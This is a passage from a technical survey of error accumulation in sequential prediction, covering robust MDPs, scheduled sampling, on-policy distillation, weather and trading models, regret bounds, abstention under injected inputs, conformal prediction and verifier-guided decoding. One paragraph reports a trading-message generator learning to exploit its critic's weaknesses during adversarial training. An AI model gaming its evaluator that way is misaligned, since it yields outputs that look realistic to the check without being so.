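where $r$ is the reward for the step. We can compute $V_1$, then $V_2$, and so on, solving one small problem for each state and action. If $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ is a total variation ball, the inner minimum just moves the permitted amount of probability from the best outcomes to the worst one.

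*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the subject, helps explain why this works. A policy is also a product of separate choices, one for each state, so nature's problem has the same structure as the agent's.

A weaker assumption, s-rectangularity, lets nature choose separately in each state but links its choices for the actions available there. Suppose nature can ruin either of two actions but not both. A policy that always takes the same action will fail in the worst case, while one that tosses a coin succeeds half the time. This assumes that nature knows the policy's probabilities but not the action it will draw, a common convention that *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) states explicitly. Randomising doesn't help in this way when every state and action has a separate set.

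### The price of a fresh choice at every step

Suppose a car can take a fast lane, which earns a reward of 1 per step, or a slow lane with a guard rail, which earns 0.7. The learned model predicts no danger in either lane. At each step in the fast lane, the ambiguity set allows a total variation distance of 0.01 from the model's prediction, so in the worst case the car goes into a ditch with probability 0.01. A car in the ditch earns nothing for that step or any later one.

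With $t$ steps left, the fast lane guarantees $0.99(1 + V_{t-1})$ and the slow lane $0.7 + V_{t-1}$. The fast lane is better only when $V_{t-1}$ is below 29, because the risk matters more when the car has more future reward to lose. Over 100 steps, the robust policy therefore takes the slow lane for the first 65 and the fast lane for the last 35. It guarantees a reward of 74.9, compared with 62.8 for staying in the fast lane. If the learned model is right, the robust policy earns 80.5 out of a possible 100.

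These small changes can add up to a large change in the whole sequence. As in the token example without recovery, the chance that nothing has gone wrong after 100 steps can fall to $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, so the total variation distance between whole sequences can reach a maximum of 0.63. A single ambiguity set over whole sequences with radius 0.01 allows a distance of only 0.01, and under that set the fast lane guarantees 99 out of 100.

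The whole-sequence set allows some changes that the stepwise set forbids, because it lets nature change the transitions completely after any history that occurs less than 1% of the time. To cover a persistent risk of 0.01 per step, the whole-sequence set would need a radius of 0.63. Nature could then put the car in the ditch at the first step 63% of the time, and the fast lane would guarantee only 37. Rectangularity therefore better describes a hazard that recurs at every step, such as ice on the road, while a single budget better describes a fault that affects few runs.

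Rectangularity fits poorly when one unknown quantity affects many states. Suppose success requires a coin to land heads in one state and tails in the next, and its probability of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. If both tosses use the same coin, the chance of success is at least $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$. A rectangular set also allows the probability of heads to be 0.4 for the first toss and 0.6 for the second, which lowers the guarantee to 0.16.

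*Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) studies sets in which a few shared factors determine the transitions of many states. In its experiment, the policy that was optimal for the estimated model had a worst-case reward of 35.63 over such a set and 31.51 over an s-rectangular set. Optimising against the s-rectangular set raised the worst-case reward over that set to 38.69, but possibly by giving up reward under other plausible transitions. Keeping both the shared structure and the simple recursion is hard. Under the conditions examined in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), whenever a recursion of this kind solves a non-rectangular model, some rectangular set gives each policy the same worst-case value as the original set.

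### Carrying a set of distributions through a rollout

Wasserstein distance suits continuous states better than total variation, and its radius follows a recursion we have already met. Suppose that at step $t$ the state's distribution is within 1-Wasserstein distance $\rho_t$ of a predicted distribution. Pair the two so that states are $\rho_t$ apart on average. A map with Lipschitz constant $L$ stretches each pair by at most $L$, and a new error of average size at most $\varepsilon$ enlarges the radius again:

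$$\rho_{t+1} \le L\rho_t + \varepsilon.$$

The radius therefore grows exactly as the error bound for a single trajectory did, but it limits only the average movement, so a few rollouts may be much further off. The bound $\varepsilon$ must also hold for every distribution in the current set, including those that assign probability to states outside the data.

A single radius discards information about direction. Suppose a system doubles one coordinate and halves the other at each step. A starting radius of 0.1 becomes 102.4 after ten steps, and the resulting ball allows an error that large in both coordinates, even though uncertainty in the second has shrunk to about 0.0001.

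Aolaritei, Lanzetti and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional Uncertainty Propagation via Optimal Transport*, avoid this loss by changing the transport cost instead of the radius. If $f$ is one-to-one and reaches every point of the output space, they set the transport cost between two outputs equal to the cost between the corresponding inputs. The new set then contains exactly the distributions that $f$ can produce from the old one. In the example, movement in the first coordinate gets a low transport cost and movement in the second a high one. For linear maps, exactness requires only that the map reach every output. In other cases, or when independent noise with an uncertain distribution is added, they obtain a larger set that contains all the possible distributions.

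Aolaritei, Lanzetti and Dörfler (2023), in *Capture, Propagate, and Control Distributional Uncertainty*, put one ambiguity set around the whole sequence of noise values, which they estimate from a limited number of recordings. A linear system maps this set exactly to a set of trajectories, from which they derive a tube that contains the trajectories with high probability. This avoids enlarging the radius at each step, but uncertainty can still grow when the system itself stretches distances. The exact result also requires a one-to-one map, so it doesn't apply to a neural network that maps many inputs to the same output.

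### Scheduled sampling and noisy inputs

The formal methods require someone to choose a radius for the set of distributions. Training on the model's own outputs avoids that choice, but it requires deciding what the correct next element is after a history the model generated.

Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed scheduled sampling in 2015. During training, each input is the recorded element with probability $\beta$ and the model's own sample otherwise. The target remains the next element of the recording. $\beta$ starts near 1 and gradually decreases, so the model adapts to its own outputs.

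Ferenc Huszár objected in the same year that this objective is inconsistent, meaning that a wrong model can score better on it than the true process, even with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser. Suppose half of all sentences in a language are "left left" and the other half are "right right". Teacher forcing would learn perfectly that the second word repeats the first. But if the recording is "left left" and the model samples "right" as the first word, scheduled sampling trains it to continue "right" with "left". With $\beta = 0.5$, the recorded second word matches the first word in the input only 75% of the time, so the model that minimises the loss writes a mismatched pair in a quarter of its sentences. At $\beta = 0$, its prediction of the second word does not depend on the first at all.

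The objection matters less when the model's sample stays close to the recorded element, as it may in numerical forecasting, but results are mixed even there. Green and colleagues compared scheduled sampling with teacher forcing on three series. Scheduled sampling raised squared rollout error by 4% to 7% on electricity transformer readings, depending on the horizon, and lowered it by 3% to 11% on the simulated Mackey-Glass series. On weather data the average change was at most 2%, well within the variation between runs.

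Noise injection is cheaper because it requires no rollouts. It adds random noise to the recorded inputs and leaves the targets unchanged. Suppose the true process is $x_{t+1} = 1.1x_t$ and the inputs have variance $v$. If we add independent noise of variance $n$, the best linear predictor has slope

$$1.1 \cdot \frac{v}{v + n},$$

which is exactly 1 when $n = 0.1v$. The model becomes less sensitive to errors in its input but is now wrong on clean inputs, the same trade-off as limiting the Lipschitz constant directly. Unlike disturbing an expert during recording, noise injection doesn't show the real consequences of a disturbance, since the target is still what followed the clean input.

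### On-policy distillation and excess accumulated error

A teacher model can supply a better target. Ordinary distillation trains a student to match a teacher's next-token probabilities on fixed texts. On-policy distillation does this on text the student generates, with the teacher giving its probabilities after each of the student's histories. The teacher serves as the expert in DAgger, whose bound depends on the learner's error on the states it visits itself. Huszár's objection doesn't apply, because a student that matches the teacher's probabilities after every history it can reach also has the teacher's distribution over whole sequences.

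To find out whether such training reduces drift, we have to separate drift from the errors a student makes even on good histories. Excess accumulated error does this. Arora and colleagues proposed it in 2022, and Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues (2026), in *DistillLens*, use a later version. Let $p$ be the teacher, $q$ the student and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before step $t$. Over $\ell$ tokens, the student's total divergence from the teacher on its own histories is

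$$R(\ell) = \sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim q}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid y_{<t}),\, q(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big)\big].$$

Let $B(\ell)$ be the same sum with histories from the teacher. The excess accumulated error is

$$\frac{R(\ell) - B(\ell)}{B(\ell)} \times 100\%.$$

Suppose the student's divergence from the teacher is 0.01 per token on the teacher's histories and on its own histories without mistakes, but 0.05 on its own histories with a mistake. If 20% of the histories in its rollouts contain a mistake, its average divergence in rollouts is 0.018 per token, which is 80% higher than on the teacher's histories.

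A student can have a low excess and still be inaccurate. For the two coins, which ignore their history, the excess is zero at any length, although long sequences are easy to tell apart. The baseline $B(\ell)$ is the KL divergence between whole sequences, which limits the difference in any event's probability. The percentage can rise when a student improves, if its error on clean histories falls faster than its error on flawed ones. Computing the measure also requires the teacher's probabilities after any history, so it can't be used on human text.

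Dhakal and colleagues distilled a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters into one with 120 million. They scored answers to instructions on five benchmarks by their word overlap with a reference answer:

| Method | Histories in training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard distillation | Fixed texts | 17.20 |
| GKD | Student's own | 17.51 |
| DistiLLM | Student's own | 17.88 |
| DistillLens | Fixed texts | 21.12 |
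| MiniLLM | Student's own | 21.32 |
| DistillLens with MiniLLM | Both | 21.86 |

DistillLens also matches the teacher's intermediate layers. Without training on the student's outputs, it had a lower excess accumulated error than standard distillation, and it trained faster than the on-policy methods. A student can therefore become less prone to drift just by imitating its teacher better. The on-policy methods also differ in their losses, so the gap of almost four points between GKD and MiniLLM can't come from the choice of histories alone.

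### Fine-tuning on the model's own forecasts

In weather forecasting, no teacher is available to show what would follow a slightly wrong atmosphere, so Cai and Lin (2026), in *Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud*, use the recorded weather as the target. They first trained Aurora, Microsoft's pretrained weather model, to predict one step ahead in a particular region. They then froze a copy, used it to predict the state at time $t$ from the previous state, and trained the unfrozen model to predict the real state at $t+1$ from this slightly wrong input.

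Even after one step, a small classifier given the network's internal representations could distinguish predicted states from real ones with nearly perfect accuracy, though the maps looked alike to people.

Cai and Lin compared their method with four others. Rollout tuning trains on several consecutive predictions, and a replay buffer stores states from earlier rollouts for reuse. Feature matching, which trains against a classifier of real and predicted states, gave no improvement in temperature error. For the rest, the mean absolute error in temperature two metres above the ground, in degrees, was as follows after seven days:

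| Additional training | Around Taiwan | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 5.25 | 5.30 |
| Rollout tuning | 2.90 | 4.83 | 5.08 |
| Replay buffer | 2.73 | 4.57 | 4.73 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.69 | 5.07 | 4.89 |
| Own one-step predictions | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.66 |

Training on one-step predictions reduced the error by 9% to 14%. In Europe the replay buffer did better on all four variables reported, perhaps because its states come from deeper in the rollout. Noise was less dependable, and in Europe it left the error in upper-air temperature 6% higher than no additional training did. The distribution of forecasts improved more than their accuracy. A standard distance between the distributions of real and predicted states fell by a third around Taiwan and by more than half in the other two regions.

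A second weather model, which Cai and Lin trained from scratch, is weak evidence because its forecasts were unusable even after its seven-day temperature error fell from 29.4 to 27.9 degrees.

They also prove, for linear models, that the loss after $k$ steps is at most twice the loss of their training objective plus two other terms. One measures how far the model's forecast for $k-1$ steps ahead differs from its forecast for one step ahead. This term is zero when $k = 2$, but for a week-long forecast it is about as large as the change in the weather, so the theorem guarantees little for long forecasts.

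### Does it matter whose mistakes they are?

The weather comparison changes several things at once, whereas *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* varies only the source of the training histories. Its retriever answers questions that require several documents. At each step it receives the question and the passages found so far, and looks for the next one. The correct target is the earliest required passage still missing, so it is known for every history, however flawed.

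On questions that need four passages, 70% of the histories at the third step already contained a wrong passage. Deleting the wrong passages from flawed histories raised the teacher-forced retriever's success rate at the next step from 20.8% to 32.1%. The rate was 67% on histories that had been clean from the start, so most of the gap came from harder questions and missing earlier passages.

They then trained otherwise identical retrievers, replacing half of the correct histories with flawed ones. On 1,000 test questions, the share for which all the required passages were among the top five results was:

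| Other half of the training histories | Complete results |
|---|---|
| Correct histories (teacher forcing) | 44.6% |
| Correct histories with random wrong passages | 47.9% |
| Histories from one run of the teacher-forced retriever | 48.4% |
| Histories from the current retriever, renewed every epoch | 50.5% |

Training on artificial mistakes produced over half of the gain, and adding the retriever's own mistakes, collected once, helped little. The rest of the gain came from collecting new mistakes as the retriever changed. But each row of the table is a single training run, and the version that kept collecting mistakes averaged 49.3% across five runs, so its advantage on these questions is probably smaller than in the table. The advantage was larger, at 5 and 6 percentage points, in single runs on two harder question sets with longer chains.

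On-policy training helped mainly with recovery. The experimenters gave each retriever the same histories and recorded how often it found a missing passage next. After a history with no wrong passages, the training raised this rate only from 67.0% to 69.0%. After one wrong passage, the rate rose from 25.0% to 35.8%, and after two or more it doubled from 14.5% to 29.2%. In the token example, this corresponds to a higher return probability $r$ with almost the same error rate $\varepsilon$.

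### Training whole rollouts against a critic

Sometimes individual steps have no target to train on. In *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading*, Bismuth, Mohl and colleagues (2026) trained a model that generates the stream of orders and cancellations for Google's stock. Once the model places an order that no one really placed, the historical record can't show how the market would have responded. They therefore trained a second network, the critic, to tell real sequences of 500 messages from generated ones, and adjusted the model to make its sequences harder to identify. The exchange simulator that executes the orders has no usable gradient, so they tried small random changes to the model's weights and moved the weights towards the changes that produced sequences the critic scored as more realistic.

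Drift was measured by comparing the frequencies of real and generated values at each position across 4,096 test sequences. Before the additional training, the KL divergence between them was 3.1 times as large in the last 25 messages as in the first 25. Afterwards, the ratio was 2.3, averaged over ten runs. The divergence accumulated above its starting level fell by 26% (95% interval 20% to 33%). Using the same computing budget for more next-token training had no clear effect, and random changes to the weights increased the accumulated divergence by 27%.

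The ratio can be misleading on its own. A version with a different optimiser slowed the growth even more, but its divergence in the first 25 messages was 75% higher than the original model's. By message 500, its total divergence was 1.0% below the original model's, compared with 11.3% for the main method. Comparing frequencies one position at a time also misses errors in how messages depend on each other.

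In three longer pilot runs, realism improved for 15 to 20 training steps and then declined as the model learned to exploit the critic's weaknesses. One run ended with an error on the realism benchmark 25% larger than the original model's. Bismuth and colleagues therefore used a separate set of market statistics to decide when to stop training. The selected models reduced the average error on these statistics by 17.6% on later trading days, but the error in the gap between buying and selling prices rose by 34%. The critic received the messages but not the resulting list of open orders, which determines that gap.

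### States that neither the data nor the rollouts visit

Training on rollouts covers the states that the model reaches from its training prompts or starting points. An attacker, a planner or a new kind of prompt can take it to other states. If a planner visits no state more than $w$ times as often as training does, the average squared error on the planner's states is at most $w$ times the average on the training states. If the planner spends half its time in states that make up 0.1% of the training data, $w$ is at least 500. If it visits states that never occur in training, no finite $w$ exists, and a model with zero training error can be arbitrarily wrong there.

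Planners tend to find such states because they search for plans with low predicted cost. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* proves that the chosen plan's true cost exceeds the best plan's by at most $2g$, where $g$ is the largest gap between predicted and true cost over all candidate plans. Its planner draws 300 candidates at a time, so if the model badly underestimates the cost of one plan in 300, about 63% of draws contain at least one such plan.

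In the paper's experiments, ordinary validation loss had a rank correlation of 0.02 with control success, while a measure of rollout accuracy on states the planner could reach had a correlation of 0.62. Training on rollouts raised success only from 88.0% to 88.7% on a navigation task, but from 84.7% to 91.3% on an object-pushing task. Those rollouts may have covered some of the states that mattered, although each average comes from three runs and one weak run accounts for part of the gain.

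A robust decision process can handle states that never appear in the data. If the ambiguity set allows every possible transition from those states, the worst case is bad enough that the policy avoids them whenever it can. This means it also avoids states that are safe and useful but happen to be missing from the data.

### Histories without a known continuation

Green and colleagues prove that if the best one-step predictor ever leads from an observed context to an unobserved one, some other predictor has the same one-step error but gives a different two-step forecast. Teacher forcing can't distinguish between the two predictors. Collecting the new context provides another training input, but not necessarily its target.

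They tested this by collecting the inputs that a teacher-forced model generated, holding them fixed, and training new predictors on them with the recorded future as the target. The new predictors often matched or beat the original on the Mackey-Glass and weather series but did much worse on the transformer readings, so training on self-generated inputs was not enough. On those readings, scheduled sampling's average rollout error was 4% to 7% above that of teacher forcing. When the inputs were marked as observations or predictions, it was 4% to 14% below. But the results varied widely between runs, and on weather data the same marking raised the error at short horizons by 58% on average.

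For open-ended text, choosing the missing target often takes judgement. If a model has made a false claim halfway through an answer, it could correct the claim, work around it or continue consistently with it. Ordinary documents contain few examples of a writer noticing such a mistake, because most writers remove their mistakes before publishing. A teacher model can always supply next-token probabilities, but it may have seen no more histories containing these mistakes than the student has, and a student that matches it perfectly reproduces whatever it does after them.

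## What feedback from outside changes: regret, abstention and verification

Even a model trained on its own mistakes can rely only on its own outputs when it runs. If a sensor, a later event or a program that checks the output provides the truth during the run, much stronger guarantees become possible, including some that need no assumption about where the inputs come from.

### Resetting the rollout

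In the temperature example with $L = 1.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the uncorrected bound reaches 1,378 after 100 steps. If a thermometer supplies the true value every 10 steps and the rollout restarts from it, the bound never exceeds 0.16, its value after 10 steps, however long the run. The cap is 0.57 with a reading every 20 steps and 1.6 with one every 30, so it grows exponentially with the gap between readings instead of the horizon. If the thermometer may be off by 0.02, that error grows 2.6-fold before the next reading, and the cap for 10-step gaps rises to 0.21.

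Resets help discrete predictors in the same way. With an error rate of 0.001, the token process that never recovers by itself emits an average of 368 wrong tokens out of 1,000. If someone resets it after every tenth token, the average falls to about 5.5 and grows only linearly with length.

### Regret against the best expert

A reset corrects the state but leaves the predictor unchanged. Feedback can also show which predictor to trust. Suppose $n$ forecasters, called experts, each predict every day whether it will rain. A learner sees their predictions, makes its own, and then finds out whether it rained. Its regret is the number of mistakes it makes minus the number made by the best single expert, chosen in hindsight. Regret bounds hold for every sequence of outcomes, including one that an adversary picks.

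The weighted majority algorithm gives each expert a weight of 1, predicts whichever answer has more weight behind it, and halves the weight of every expert that was wrong. When the learner errs, experts with at least half the total weight have erred too, so the total falls to at most three quarters of its previous value, a step that *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes* (2025) spells out. After $M$ mistakes the total is at most $n(3/4)^M$. An expert with $m$ mistakes still has weight $2^{-m}$, which cannot exceed the total. Therefore

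$$M \le \frac{m + \log_2 n}{\log_2(4/3)} \approx 2.4\,(m + \log_2 n).$$

With $n = 1{,}000$ experts, the best of whom makes $m = 20$ mistakes, the learner makes at most 72 mistakes, however long the sequence is. *Online Learning of Neural Networks* (2025) gives a bound with a rounder constant, $3(m + \log n)$, and shows that it also holds for more than two possible answers. If one expert is perfect, the learner can discard every expert who errs and follow the majority of the rest. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) shows that the learner then makes at most $\log_2 n$ mistakes, which is 9 for 1,000 experts.

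The factor of 2.4 allows many mistakes when even the best expert is often wrong. A milder penalty than halving brings the factor close to 2, according to the analysis in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), but no deterministic learner can get below 2. If one expert always says "rain", another always says "dry", and the weather is always the opposite of the learner's prediction, the learner is wrong every day, while the better expert is wrong on at most half the days.

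Choosing an expert at random, with probabilities that follow the weights, removes the factor. *Algorithms and Improved bounds for online learning under finite hypothesis class* (2019) proves that the expected regret over $T$ rounds is then at most $\sqrt{T \ln(n)/2}$. For 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, this is 186. If the best expert is wrong 2,000 times, the random learner makes at most 2,186 mistakes in expectation, compared with about 4,840 under the bound for halving. The bound on expected regret holds even if the weather depends on everything except the learner's random choice that day.

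The regret bound requires the true outcome in every round. In a free-running rollout nobody reveals it, so the weights never change and the bound does not apply. DAgger could use a regret bound only because the expert labelled the states that the learner visited. Regret also compares the learner with the experts only on the inputs that occurred. If the learner's choices affect later inputs, low regret doesn't show that it did as well as an expert would have done if in control from the start.

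### Easy at random, impossible in the worst order

The bound $\log_2 n$ gives no guarantee for an infinite class of predictors, and the number of mistakes can then depend heavily on the order of the inputs. Suppose the correct answer for an input $x$ between 0 and 1 is 1 if $x$ is at least some unknown threshold, and 0 otherwise. The learner knows that the threshold lies between the largest input labelled 0 and the smallest labelled 1, so it can make mistakes only on inputs in that gap.

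The $t$-th input falls in the gap only if it is one of the two inputs closest to the threshold so far, one on each side. If the inputs are independent draws from one distribution, every order is equally likely, so this has probability at most $2/t$. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner makes at most about 19 mistakes on average.

An adversary can instead present the midpoint of the gap each round and make the correct answer the opposite of the learner's prediction. The gap halves each time but never closes, so some threshold always fits all the answers, and the learner is wrong in every round. If there were only a million evenly spaced thresholds, the gap would close after about 20 rounds, in line with the bound for a perfect expert.

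Learning theory has one measure of complexity for random inputs and another for inputs chosen by an adversary. A class of functions shatters a set of inputs if its functions can give the inputs every combination of labels, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, because no threshold can label the smaller of two inputs 1 and the larger 0. A finite VC dimension is enough for learning from random inputs. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on every deterministic learner, and for thresholds it is infinite.

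### Injected inputs and the option to abstain

Few real streams are purely random or purely adversarial. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes a model between the two. In each round the input is either a fresh draw from a clean distribution or chosen by an attacker, who may inject any number of inputs. The learner predicts 0 or 1 or abstains, and it never learns which inputs were injected. Every wrong prediction counts against it, but an abstention counts only if the input was clean.

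For thresholds, the learner can abstain whenever the input falls in the gap. It then makes no mistakes, and Goel and colleagues show that it abstains on at most $2\log T$ clean inputs on average. Injected inputs come with correct labels, so they can only narrow the gap.

A learner that answers only when certain does badly on richer classes. Suppose the correct answer is 1 on two separate intervals and the second is very rarely sampled. The second interval could be almost anywhere, so the learner abstains nearly all the time. A better learner sometimes risks a mistake if the mistake would be very informative.

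Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, make this precise for a known clean distribution. Let $V$ be the set of functions still under consideration, $d$ the VC dimension of the class, and $\rho_k(V)$ the probability that $V$ shatters $k$ fresh clean inputs. For a chosen $\beta > 0$, the learner tracks

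$$\Theta(V) = \sum_{k=0}^{d} \beta^k \rho_k(V),$$

which measures how much remains undecided. For each new input, it computes the value that $\Theta$ would have if the label were 0 and if it were 1. If both exceed three quarters of the current value, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label with the larger value, so a mistake cuts $\Theta$ to at most three quarters, just as a mistake cuts the total weight in weighted majority. Since $\Theta$ starts at no more than $(1 + \beta)^d$ and never falls below 1,

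$$\text{mistakes} \le \frac{d \ln(1 + \beta)}{\ln(4/3)}.$$

Abstentions on clean inputs are rare because an input that leaves both values large must extend unusually many shattered sets. A clean draw does this with probability at most $2/\beta$, so the expected number of such abstentions over $T$ rounds is at most $2T/\beta$.

With $d = 5$, $T = 10{,}000$ and $\beta = 10{,}000$, the learner makes at most 160 mistakes and, in expectation, at most two needless abstentions, even if 9,000 of the inputs were injected. Raising $\beta$ to a million lowers the bound on expected needless abstentions to 0.02 but raises the mistake bound to 240. The original bound of Goel and colleagues grew with $d^2$ instead of $d$. The new bound is still informative at 10,000 rounds only for dimensions up to 312, which covers a linear classifier with a few hundred features but not a large neural network.

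If the learner doesn't know the clean distribution, it can't estimate $\rho_k$ from the history, because the attacker can distort any frequency by injecting many copies of one input. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension in this setting, with mistakes and needless abstentions both growing roughly like $T^{3/4}$. Blanchard and colleagues improve the trade-off with a learner that, for any $0 \le s < 1$, makes on the order of $T^s$ mistakes and $dT^{1-s}$ needless abstentions. They also prove that for some classes no learner can improve on these rates.

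The lower bound uses a sequence of many blocks that look alike, only one of which is clean. New inputs keep appearing on which any prediction is risky. A learner that predicts on them risks mistakes in every block. Abstaining is penalized only in the clean block, but the learner can't tell which block that is, so it can't limit its predictions to that block.

The two bounds grow at the same rate, but their constants are far apart. For $d = 5$ and $T = 10{,}000$, balancing the two kinds of error gives a bound of 1,345 mistakes, while the corresponding lower bound on the sum of both is only 0.2. When the distribution is unknown, the attacker's knowledge also matters. The trade-off holds for an oblivious attacker, who fixes all injections in advance. Against an attacker who reacts to the learner, Blanchard and colleagues need extra structure in the class, and their bound on abstentions for linear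 classifiers contains a factor of $\log^5 T$, which is about 66,000 at 10,000 rounds.

These results all make the strong assumption that the attacker alters only inputs and that one fixed function in the class correctly labels every input, clean or injected. In the basic version, the learner also sees the correct label when it abstains. This fits a processor that guesses which way a program will branch, because running the program soon reveals the right branch whether or not the processor guessed. Similar guarantees hold if the learner doesn't see the label after abstaining.

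For binary predictions and a known clean distribution, the mistake bound can cover inputs that the learner has corrupted through its own earlier errors, because the bound allows the attacker to react to everything the learner has done. But someone must supply the correct answer after each mistake, and that answer must depend only on the input. The toy system of Green and colleagues breaks the second condition because the same pair of numbers needs different continuations in real data and in rollouts.

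### Coverage in the long run

A forecaster can also express doubt by giving a range. Conformal prediction turns any model's forecasts into sets that should contain the truth with a chosen probability, say 90%. It measures the model's errors on held-out data and makes the sets just wide enough to have covered 90% of the outcomes there. The guarantee requires past and future data to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, so it no longer holds if the data distribution shifts.

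Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the width as the truth comes in. Let $\alpha$ be the target miss rate, here 0.1, and let $\mathrm{err}_t$ be 1 if the set at step $t$ missed the truth and 0 otherwise. The method builds each set for a working miss rate $\alpha_t$ and then updates it:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t).$$

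A miss lowers $\alpha_t$ and widens the next set, while a hit narrows it slightly. If $\alpha_t$ drops below 0, the set contains every possible value and cannot miss, so $\alpha_t$ rises again. The reverse happens above 1. It therefore stays between $-\gamma$ and $1 + \gamma$, and since its total movement is $\gamma$ times the accumulated difference between target and actual misses, that difference is bounded:

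$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha_1, 1 - \alpha_1\} + \gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

The bound holds for any sequence. With the step size $\gamma = 0.005$ that Gibbs and Candès used and $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, the miss rate over 10,000 steps is between 8.2% and 11.8%. Over 1,000 steps it may be as high as 28%, and over 100 steps the bound allows any miss rate.

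The guarantee applies to average coverage over time, not to any particular step. Starting from $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, the sets can miss the true value 23 times in a row before they widen to include everything. A forecaster could also meet the target by giving the set of all values nine times out of ten and the empty set the tenth time. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) makes the same criticism, that long-run coverage does not rule out uninformative sets or poor coverage at a given time. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) obtains a result for shorter periods by also assuming that the probability of coverage changes smoothly with $\alpha_t$.

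In practice the misses don't have to cluster. Gibbs and Candès forecast the volatility of 12 stocks and measured coverage over moving windows of 500 trading days. A version with fixed $\alpha_t$ failed clearly on some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive version did well on all 12. On the four stocks they show in detail, its coverage varied no more than it would if misses were independent and occurred at a 10% rate.

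Keeping the average miss rate too close to its target makes individual steps worse. Over a million rounds, an ideal forecaster that misses each round independently with 10% probability would have a standard deviation of 300 in its number of misses. With the settings above, the adaptive method's count is never more than 181 from its target. The method can only achieve this by making its sets too narrow after a stretch with unusually few misses and too wide after a stretch with unusually many.

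*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows when guaranteeing long-run coverage on every sequence worsens step-by-step coverage on independent data. Suppose a method must keep its average miss rate within order $T^{-b}$ of the target on every sequence. If $b$ is at most 1/2, a method can still match the rate of ordinary conformal prediction on independent data, where the errors in step-by-step coverage add up to order $\sqrt{T}$. If $b$ exceeds 1/2, these errors must add up to order $T^b$. The fixed-step method has $b = 1$. Gui and colleagues reach the best possible rate by using ordinary conformal prediction and overriding it only when the running count of misses would otherwise leave its permitted range.

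These methods also stop working without the true outcomes, as in a free-running rollout, because $\mathrm{err}_t$ can't be computed. Partial feedback can be enough, though. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) treats each candidate set as an option in a repeated choice and shows that any learner whose regret grows more slowly than $T$ reaches the target coverage in the long run.

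### Checking text as it is written

The correct next token of an essay or a program can't be measured the way a thermometer measures temperature, but something may be able to check the text so far. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) considers a perfect checker that inspects the text at intervals and replaces any faulty part with a correct one. An early error then affects later tokens only until the next inspection, just as an error in predicting temperature affects later predictions only until the next thermometer reading.

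Whether such a checker can exist depends on the task. Majumdar argues that one can exist for code because brackets, types and syntax depend mostly on nearby tokens, while the quality of a line in a poem may depend on lines not yet written. But a program with perfect syntax can still do the wrong thing, so even for code a local checker catches only some errors.

A checker can instead estimate how likely a partial text is to turn out well, which makes sense for any task with a test for the finished text. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) analyses this kind of checker. If the test is pass or fail, a perfect checker scores each partial text by the probability that the language model's completion of it will pass. Multiplying each next-token probability by the checker's score for the resulting text and then rescaling gives exactly the model's output distribution,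 conditional on passing.

For example, suppose a model chooses each of 100 tokens uniformly from a, b and c, and a text passes if it contains no c. Generating whole texts until one passes would take about $4 \times 10^{17}$ attempts. With the perfect checker, the model never writes a c, chooses a and b equally often, and finishes in 100 steps. Computing the checker's scores exactly is usually intractable, so in practice people train a second network to estimate them.

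Small errors in the estimates can then accumulate. If the checker scores a text 10% too high whenever its last token is $a$, the model writes $a$ 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The texts still pass, but the total variation distance between their distribution and the right one grows to about 0.19 at 100 tokens, 0.55 at 1,000 and 0.98 at 10,000. For an error of relative size $\varepsilon$, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this distance grows at least on the order of $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$ until it nears its maximum. A checker that lags one token behind is worse, because it gives every candidate for the next token the same score and so can't guide the choice. In their example, the right distribution has a 1 in 73% of positions, but the guided model writes a 1 in only 50%.

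Their remedy, an algorithm called VGB, lets the model delete tokens as well as add them. At each step, VGB does nothing with probability one half. Otherwise it either appends a token, with weight equal to the model's probability for the token times the checker's score for the longer text, or deletes the last token, with weight equal to the checker's score for the current text. A lagging checker is useful here because a low score that comes one token late can still lead to a deletion.

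The errors cancel because the same score governs moves into and out of a partial text. In the long run, the walk makes each move as often as its reverse, and the time it spends at a finished text depends only on the model's probability for that text and its final test score. If the final test is exact, errors in the intermediate scores affect how long the walk takes but not the relative time it spends at each finished text. If the scores are off by at most a constant factor, the walk takes on the order of $H^3$ steps, up to logarithms, to produce a finished text, or $H^2$ with a modified walk. Ordinary generation takes on the order of $H$ steps.

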